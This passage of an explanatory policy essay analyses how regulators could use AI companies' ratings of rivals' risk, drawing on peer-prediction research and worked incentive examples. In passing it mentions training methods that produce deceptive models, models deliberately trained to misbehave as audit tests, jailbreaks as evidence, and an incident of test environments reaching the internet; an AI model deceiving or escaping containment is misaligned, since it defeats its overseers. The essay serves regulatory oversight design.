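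*Online Appendix for Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2021) describes the lottery, in which everyone started with 20 tickets. The researchers told some randomly selected groups that the person they ranked highest in each of four rounds would get extra tickets. They also paid some groups under the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, the peer-prediction rule for small groups. This rule requires predictions of other people's answers, so for each neighbour the owners laid out 20 orange coins to show how they thought the others would rank that person. Owners normally answered behind privacy screens, but some groups had to carry their rankings to the middle of the hall, where their neighbours could see them.

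The rankings were much less accurate when lottery tickets depended on them. In an earlier version of their article, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2020) report that the rankings' correlation with the owners' true circumstances was 24% to 35% lower. Duarte, who summarised the published article for Harvard, puts the drop at 27% to 35%. Owners favoured themselves, their relatives and their close friends.

The payments doubled the predictive power of owners' reports about each other but did little for their reports about themselves. Letting neighbours see the rankings doubled accuracy when nothing was at stake, but had no clear effect when grants were at stake. The researchers suggest that publicity may really work differently in the two situations, or that their estimates were too noisy to show whether it does.

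Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced every table in the article and found one coding error. The published correction changes the estimate of how well the owners' age, education and similar facts predict who benefits from a grant, but not the findings about honesty.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from honesty. According to J-PAL's *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs*, the payments also doubled accuracy when no grants were at stake. Owners had little reason to lie in that case, so some of the gain probably came from their thinking harder. But the payments also reduced favouritism towards relatives and close friends, which suggests they made owners more honest too.

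The stakes were tiny compared with those for AI companies. The researchers set the payments so that an honest owner would earn about $1.70 extra, two-thirds of a day's wage. They gave out only one extra ticket per round, which raised its holder's chance in a draw by about one percentage point and was worth about $1. The payment for honesty was about as large as the favour an owner could do for a friend, although the owners didn't know how few extra tickets there were. By contrast, in the earlier model of inflation, a government needed a payment scale of $250 billion to limit a company's exaggeration to a tenth of a percentage point.

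The owners also knew each other well, reporting an average of 22 visits to another group member in the previous month. The rankings that affected the lottery were about present income, profits and assets. The researchers also asked who would profit most from a grant, which is more like forecasting a risk, but deliberately kept those answers out of the lottery. The trial therefore didn't test whether payments keep people honest about a forecast when money depends on it.

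Finally, the owners may have believed the researchers, who told them in a video that people who reported their true beliefs were more likely to earn more. An AI company would instead have its own economists work out which answer paid best.

### Knowledge that nobody else has

The Robust Bayesian Truth Serum rewards a respondent for knowing what other people will say. Suppose the question is whether a rival's next model is dangerous, and a second respondent predicts that 20% of people will say yes. The rule shifts this prediction to 40% if the first respondent says yes and to zero if the first says no. It then compares the shifted prediction with a third person's answer, and the score is one minus the square of the error.

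| First respondent's answer | Score if the third person says yes | Score if the third person says no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| No | 0 | 1 |

The first respondent can expect a higher reward for saying yes only if they think there is more than a 20% chance that the third respondent will say yes. This works well among neighbours, because an owner who has seen a busy shop can assume that others have seen it too. But suppose a developer has learned from a former employee that a rival hid a serious fault, and nobody else knows. The developer has no reason to expect more yeses than the second respondent did, so the rule doesn't reward it for reporting the fault. Yet a government would ask rivals precisely because they might know things that others don't.

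*PeerBTS* (Lyon, Lev and Mattei, 2026) describes the rule as creating "incentives to follow the pack". A developer does best by answering honestly if all the others do, but if the developers all expect each other to exaggerate one company's danger, the payments reward each of them for exaggerating it too.

### Protecting only the rater's own result

Lyon and colleagues studied peer review at scientific conferences, which often ask authors to review each other's papers. An author can improve their own chances by giving every other paper a zero. Under a strategyproof rule, nobody can improve their own result by misreporting. One simple rule of this kind splits the authors into halves and lets each half choose the winners from the other.

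A rule called PeerNomination keeps authors' reviews from affecting their own papers without splitting the authors into groups. Suppose 100 authors compete for 25 places and each reviews eight papers. Since a quarter of the papers should get in, each author approves the best two of their eight, and a paper gets in if at least half of its reviewers approve it. The drawback is that the rule may not accept exactly 25 papers.

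But this protection removes any reason to review carefully. Lyon and colleagues prove that if a rule treats everyone alike and uses only the ratings, it can't reward both honesty and effort. If the rule keeps reviewers honest, an author's reviews can't change their own chance of acceptance, so authors who care only about getting their own paper accepted won't spend time reviewing carefully.

The proposed solution, PeerBTS, also asks reviewers to predict how many others will approve each paper. Most places still go to the papers that reviewers approve, but a few are awarded by a lottery in which reviewers with higher scores under the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum have better odds. Reviewers have to read the papers to predict well, and can then also judge them properly.

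The two parts are hard to combine. If the lottery excluded authors who had already won a place, a reviewer could approve a strong competitor's paper just to get that competitor out of the lottery. PeerBTS therefore lets an author win through both the reviews and the lottery, and leaves a place empty when that happens.

The reward for effort is also weak. In simulations, the most accurate predictors received only about 20% more than the worst, even under favourable settings. In one of the paper's worked examples, a fifth of reviewers approve a paper, and everyone else's predictions are random. A reviewer who approves at random expects to score 0.50, and an honest one expects 0.68. By the same arithmetic, a reviewer who rejected everything unread would expect 0.80. The example doesn't refute the rule's guarantee, because the random predictions break its conditions. But "no" is still an easy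 guess when nearly everyone thinks a disaster is unlikely.

The real-world trial was small and tested only one of the assumptions. At a workshop with 53 submissions and 60 reviewers, participants each skimmed six papers and predicted the papers' final scores. Their predictions were off by an average of 0.69 points on a five-point scale, and a third of them had an average error below 0.25. So reviewers can predict scores, and some do it much better than others. The workshop didn't offer places as prizes, so the trial couldn't show whether PeerBTS makes reviewers more careful or more honest.

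Trout's suggestion to leave a company's answer out of its own fee is strategyproof in the same sense, but the company can still profit when a rival's costs rise. *Optimal Impartial Selection* (2013) separates a rater's interest in being selected from its interest in who else is selected, and suggests adding peer prediction to encourage truthful ratings of others. But peer prediction normally assumes that respondents care only about the payments.

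### How far payments can go

*Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) considers respondents who care about something besides being paid for accuracy. In its example, a city asks 20 experts how likely a severe flood is in the next five years. The city spends $30 million on flood barriers if they all say 0%, $130 million if they all say 100%, and a proportionate amount in between. It has $5 million to pay the experts for accuracy once the five years are over.

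Suppose one expert owns part of a construction company and gains a tenth of a cent for every extra dollar the city spends. Under the payment formula in the paper, that expert does best by overstating the chance of a flood by six percentage points. The AI company in the inflation model gained ten cents per dollar, a stake 100 times larger.

Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no limited budget can guarantee an undistorted decision when respondents have a stake in it, unless the decision ignores their answers. If the decision depends on the average answer, the distortion that a government must be prepared for is roughly proportional to

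(γ / β) × (ℓ² / n)

Here γ is the respondents' combined stake, β is the budget for accuracy payments, ℓ is how strongly the decision responds to the average answer, and n is the number of respondents. Doubling the budget halves the distortion. Making the decision half as responsive cuts the distortion by three-quarters, but also makes the government react less to a real danger.

The flood case is easier because the city eventually learns whether there was a flood. The researchers know of no peer-prediction model that handles outside stakes, so a government that wants to use rivals' answers has to limit the damage from dishonest ratings in other ways.

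| Remedy | What it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly independent respondents | Each rival's influence | Less use of what rivals know |
| Excluding the closest competitor | The strongest motive to exaggerate | Loses a well-informed source |
| Discarding extreme answers | Wild exaggeration | May discard a lone accurate warning |
| Accepting only checkable evidence | Invented or inflated danger | Leaves out judgement and secrets |
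| Inspection instead of a higher fee | Profit from a false alarm | Takes inspectors' time |
| Scoring ratings against later audits | Errors that everyone shares | Slow, and limited to what audits can find |
| Correcting for past bias | Steady exaggeration | Needs years of data |

### Giving rivals less weight

Suppose four competitors take part in a survey of 20 people and each adds 2.5 percentage points to its estimate of a rival's risk, as in the inflation model. The average rises by half a point. If the government adds 20 independent experts and keeps paying everyone at the same rate for accuracy, each competitor's answer has half as much effect on the average, so its best exaggeration falls to 1.25 points. The average then rises by an eighth of a point. If the government instead spreads the original budget over all 40 people, the accuracy pay per person also halves, so the competitors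 still add 2.5 points each and the average rises by a quarter of a point.

More respondents can also make the average more informative. When Hussam and colleagues averaged four neighbours' rankings in Amravati, each step up a five-step scale predicted an extra 673 rupees a month in profit from the grant, compared with only 91 rupees for a single neighbour's ranking. But the neighbours had each seen different things. Adding more independent AI experts won't help much if they have all read the same safety reports, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

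Some of these experts may not be fully independent either, since a developer could hire one as a consultant and hint at the answer it wanted. Wüthrich and colleagues find that bribes are easier to counter than interests the experts already have in the outcome. A briber has to pay an expert at least what the expert loses by lying, so a large enough budget for paying experts for accuracy makes bribery unprofitable.

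Giving a rival less weight also means using less of what it knows. Suppose the independent experts' combined estimate is typically off by one percentage point, the rival's honest estimate is typically off by half a point, and the two errors are unrelated. The rival adds half a point to its answer for every 1% of weight it receives, using the numbers from the inflation model.

| Weight on the rival's answer | Rival's inflation | Typical error if the rival is honest | Typical error if it inflates |
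|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 1.00 points | 1.00 points |
| 5% | 2.5 points | 0.95 points | 0.96 points |
| 10% | 5 points | 0.90 points | 1.03 points |
| 20% | 10 points | 0.81 points | 2.16 points |
| 80% | 40 points | 0.45 points | 32 points |

If the rival were honest, the government should give its rating 80% of the weight and could cut the error by more than half. Because the rival inflates its rating, the best weight is about 6%, and the error falls by only about 4%. Even with the best weight, the government in this example loses almost all the benefit of the rival's better knowledge. A more closely matched panel would gain even less from including the rival.

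Excluding the closest competitor makes sense when its motive to misreport is much stronger than the others'. The T-shirt designers on Threadless mostly sabotaged their strongest rivals, and if AI companies behave similarly, this rule would be fairly effective. But the closest competitor has probably also built the most similar models. And if only three or four companies train comparable models, the second-closest competitor may be nearly as close.

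The rule should cover allies as well as competitors, since the owners in Amravati distorted their rankings mainly by favouring people. An investor in a developer, or a company that sells it computing power, would have a reason to call that developer safe. To find such biases, Hussam and colleagues asked each owner to name every group member's closest peer in the group. A regulator could ask all the companies who competes with whom and who depends on whom, and check the answers against sales and investment records.

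Discarding extreme answers is riskier. Suppose 19 respondents put the chance of a disaster at 0.1% and one, who knows of a serious fault, puts it at 20%. The average is 1.1%, but the median (the middle answer) is still 0.1%, so the warning has no effect on it. The median also doesn't protect against exaggeration in a survey of developers alone, because most of them may be exaggerating.

A gentler version counts any answer above a limit as the limit itself. With a limit of 5%, the average in this example would be 0.35%, so the government could still tell that somebody is worried. Wüthrich and colleagues find that narrowing the range in which answers count reduces the possible distortion roughly in proportion, if the accuracy payments are concentrated in that range. The government could also ask the respondent who said 20% to explain why.

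### Asking for evidence

A regulator could go further and have rivals submit only evidence that others can check, such as a working jailbreak or a transcript of a model misbehaving. Independent experts would then estimate the danger. American hospitals can similarly take information from a doctor's competitors without letting them judge the doctor.

This makes some use of a company's self-interest. Lyon and colleagues proved that people won't make the effort to rate carefully if they have nothing to gain from it. A competitor has something to gain from finding a real fault, so it will look hard, and it can't profit from inventing one if the regulator repeats the test.

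A company rating its rivals could still be selective about whose faults it reports, as the doctors in Astoria were. The regulator could require that company to run each test on its own models too and submit both results, much as OpenAI compared Anthropic's models with its own in 2025. The rated company should also be able to reply, since OpenAI found that its automatic grader had treated the Claude models unfairly.

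The larger drawback is that much of what a developer knows about a rival isn't evidence of this kind. The developer may have learned from experience that a training method tends to produce deceptive models, but be unable to prove it without revealing its own research. It may have heard about the rival's weak security from someone bound by a confidentiality agreement. It also can't test a model that the rival hasn't released.

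These weaker hints could still help decide which companies to inspect. If rivals rated a company's danger as high, an independent evaluator would examine it, and only the evaluator's findings would affect its fee. If an inspection took up $2 million worth of the company's staff time, a competitor that gains ten cents for each dollar of the company's costs would make $200,000 from a false alarm, compared with $12.5 million from raising the fee in the inflation model. Even small payments for accuracy could outweigh a $200,000 gain.

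This works only if the inspection does little harm. If the rival had to postpone a release until the inspectors finished, a competitor might gain as much from the delay as from a ban. If the rival could release the model during the inspection, the inspectors might find a dangerous fault after millions of people had started using it. A regulator could delay releases only when strong evidence supported the rating, but it would sometimes choose wrongly.

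A charge for false alarms should be no higher than needed to cancel what a company gains from inconveniencing a rival. Most honest warnings about small risks turn out to be false alarms, as the drug petitions showed, so a large charge would stop companies from giving them.

A fixed threshold for inspections would be another mistake. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that when a decision jumps at a threshold, respondents can distort it by at least a sixteenth of the jump, however small their stake and however large the budget. The regulator could instead choose inspections by lottery, with a company's chance of inspection rising gradually with its danger ratings. If it also inspected some companies purely at random, the public couldn't infer from an inspection that anyone had accused the company.

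### Checking the ratings afterwards

Audits could also show which companies' ratings deserve attention. A government can't score a 1-in-1,000 forecast of a disaster in any reasonable time, but it can ask companies to predict what an auditor will find within months, such as whether a rival's sealed test environments can reach the internet.

Accuracy payments are much more powerful for questions like this. Under the squared penalty from the inflation model, with a scale of only $10 million, a company that believes the chance is 20% but reports 40% expects to lose $400,000. If it believes 0.1% but reports 0.2%, it has also doubled its estimate but expects to lose $10. Independent experts could then work out what the audited facts imply about the chance of a disaster.

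Audits also reward someone who is right when everyone else is wrong. If a developer had suspected in early July 2026 that Anthropic's test environments weren't sealed, peer prediction would have punished it for disagreeing with the others. An audit could have proved it right, but only if the auditor had searched the records. Even then, the auditor might have missed something, since Anthropic missed one of its own incidents in its first search.

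The government would have to wait for its answers, however, and companies would learn to predict what auditors find, which may not be accurate. Some quantities, including the chance of a disaster, can never be checked. Hussam and colleagues point out that nobody can confirm how much a grant would have raised a particular owner's profits, which is one reason they used peer prediction.

Lyon and colleagues mention another way to check raters, which other researchers designed for large online courses. Teachers mix in work whose quality they already know and reward students who grade it accurately. A regulator could likewise ask companies to examine a model that independent researchers had trained to misbehave. The results would show which companies are good at finding faults, but not whether they would be honest about a competitor.

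Once audits have produced a record, the government could correct each company's ratings, for example by subtracting two points from the next rating if past ones were two points too high on average. This also discourages exaggeration, because every point a company adds this year is subtracted from its rating next year. If next year's money is worth 91% as much to the company as this year's, only 9% of its original incentive to exaggerate remains, and the amount of exaggeration that benefits it most falls from 2.5 points to about 0.2.

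But a company could save its exaggeration for when it matters, and even build up a record of careful ratings for that purpose. If harming a rival's big release this year is worth ten times as much as anything next year, about 91% of the incentive to exaggerate remains.

The correction would also be imprecise. Suppose the errors in a company's ratings vary by about two points around its true bias because risks are hard to judge. After ten ratings, the estimate of its bias would typically be off by about 0.6 points, which is a lot when the risk is around 1%. Reducing that error to 0.1 points would take 400 ratings, and a company that rated four rivals once a year would take 100 years to provide that many.

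Comparing a company's ratings with the independent experts' average would produce data faster, but it would penalize accurate ratings that differ from that average. If a company correctly rated a danger two points higher than the experts did, its next warning would be reduced by two points.

### Sharing the bill after an accident

The shared layer of the Price-Anderson Act gives nuclear operators a reason to care about each other's safety without requiring them to rate each other. Trout and colleagues discuss a similar arrangement for AI, in which the rest of the industry would pay whatever the responsible company couldn't. They expect this to encourage companies to police each other.

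Suppose four developers would have to split a $20 billion bill equally if a fifth caused a disaster. A developer that puts the chance at 1% a year expects to pay $50 million a year. If it tells the fifth company about a real fault, and fixing that fault halves the risk, the developer's expected bill falls by $25 million a year. A warning about an imaginary fault saves nothing. Shared payment therefore rewards accurate warnings, as long as the fifth company acts on them.

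It also discourages reciprocal leniency. In the earlier example, two companies that went easy on each other each saved $20 million a year in fees. If this leniency let each company's risk rise by half a percentage point, each would expect to pay another $25 million a year for the other's accidents, so the arrangement would no longer be worthwhile.

But shared payment doesn't stop a company from profiting when a rival's fee goes up. In the inflation model, each point added to the rival's estimate still earns a competitor $5 million, whether or not the danger is real. Shared payment can even strengthen the motive to inflate ratings, because a higher fee may lead the rival to train fewer models, which reduces the bill its competitors expect to share.

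Companies have an even stronger motive to exaggerate their rivals' danger if they pay into a common fund in advance. Suppose the five members of a mutual insurer must together raise a fixed sum each year. Every extra dollar one member pays saves each of the other four 25 cents, on top of the ten cents each gains in the market. The most profitable exaggeration then rises from 2.5 points to 8.75. A mutual would do better to base premiums on inspections by its own staff than on members' ratings of each other.

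The size of the shared layer also matters. The nuclear operators' $13 billion is less than a thousandth of what the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States, so if AI companies had a layer of that size, the government would still bear nearly all the cost of such a disaster. The companies would have a reason to warn each other about accidents, but little more reason to worry about a pandemic than about a $20 billion accident.

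A government would be making a mistake if its only rule for encouraging warnings was to give companies a discount on their share of the bill for an accident when they had rated the responsible company as dangerous. A high rating would save money after an accident and cost nothing otherwise, so every company would give every rival the highest rating available.

Companies would have to pay for the discount. Suppose a company that rates a rival at 3% instead of 1% pays $20 million a year and gets $1 billion off its share of the bill if the rival causes a disaster. If it believes the risk is 3%, the discount is worth $30 million a year, more than it pays. If it believes the risk is 1%, the discount is worth only $10 million, so it loses $10 million a year by exaggerating. That loss is just enough to cancel what it would gain from adding two points to the rival's estimate in the inflation model.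 The discount would be of little use to a company that couldn't afford its share of the bill anyway.
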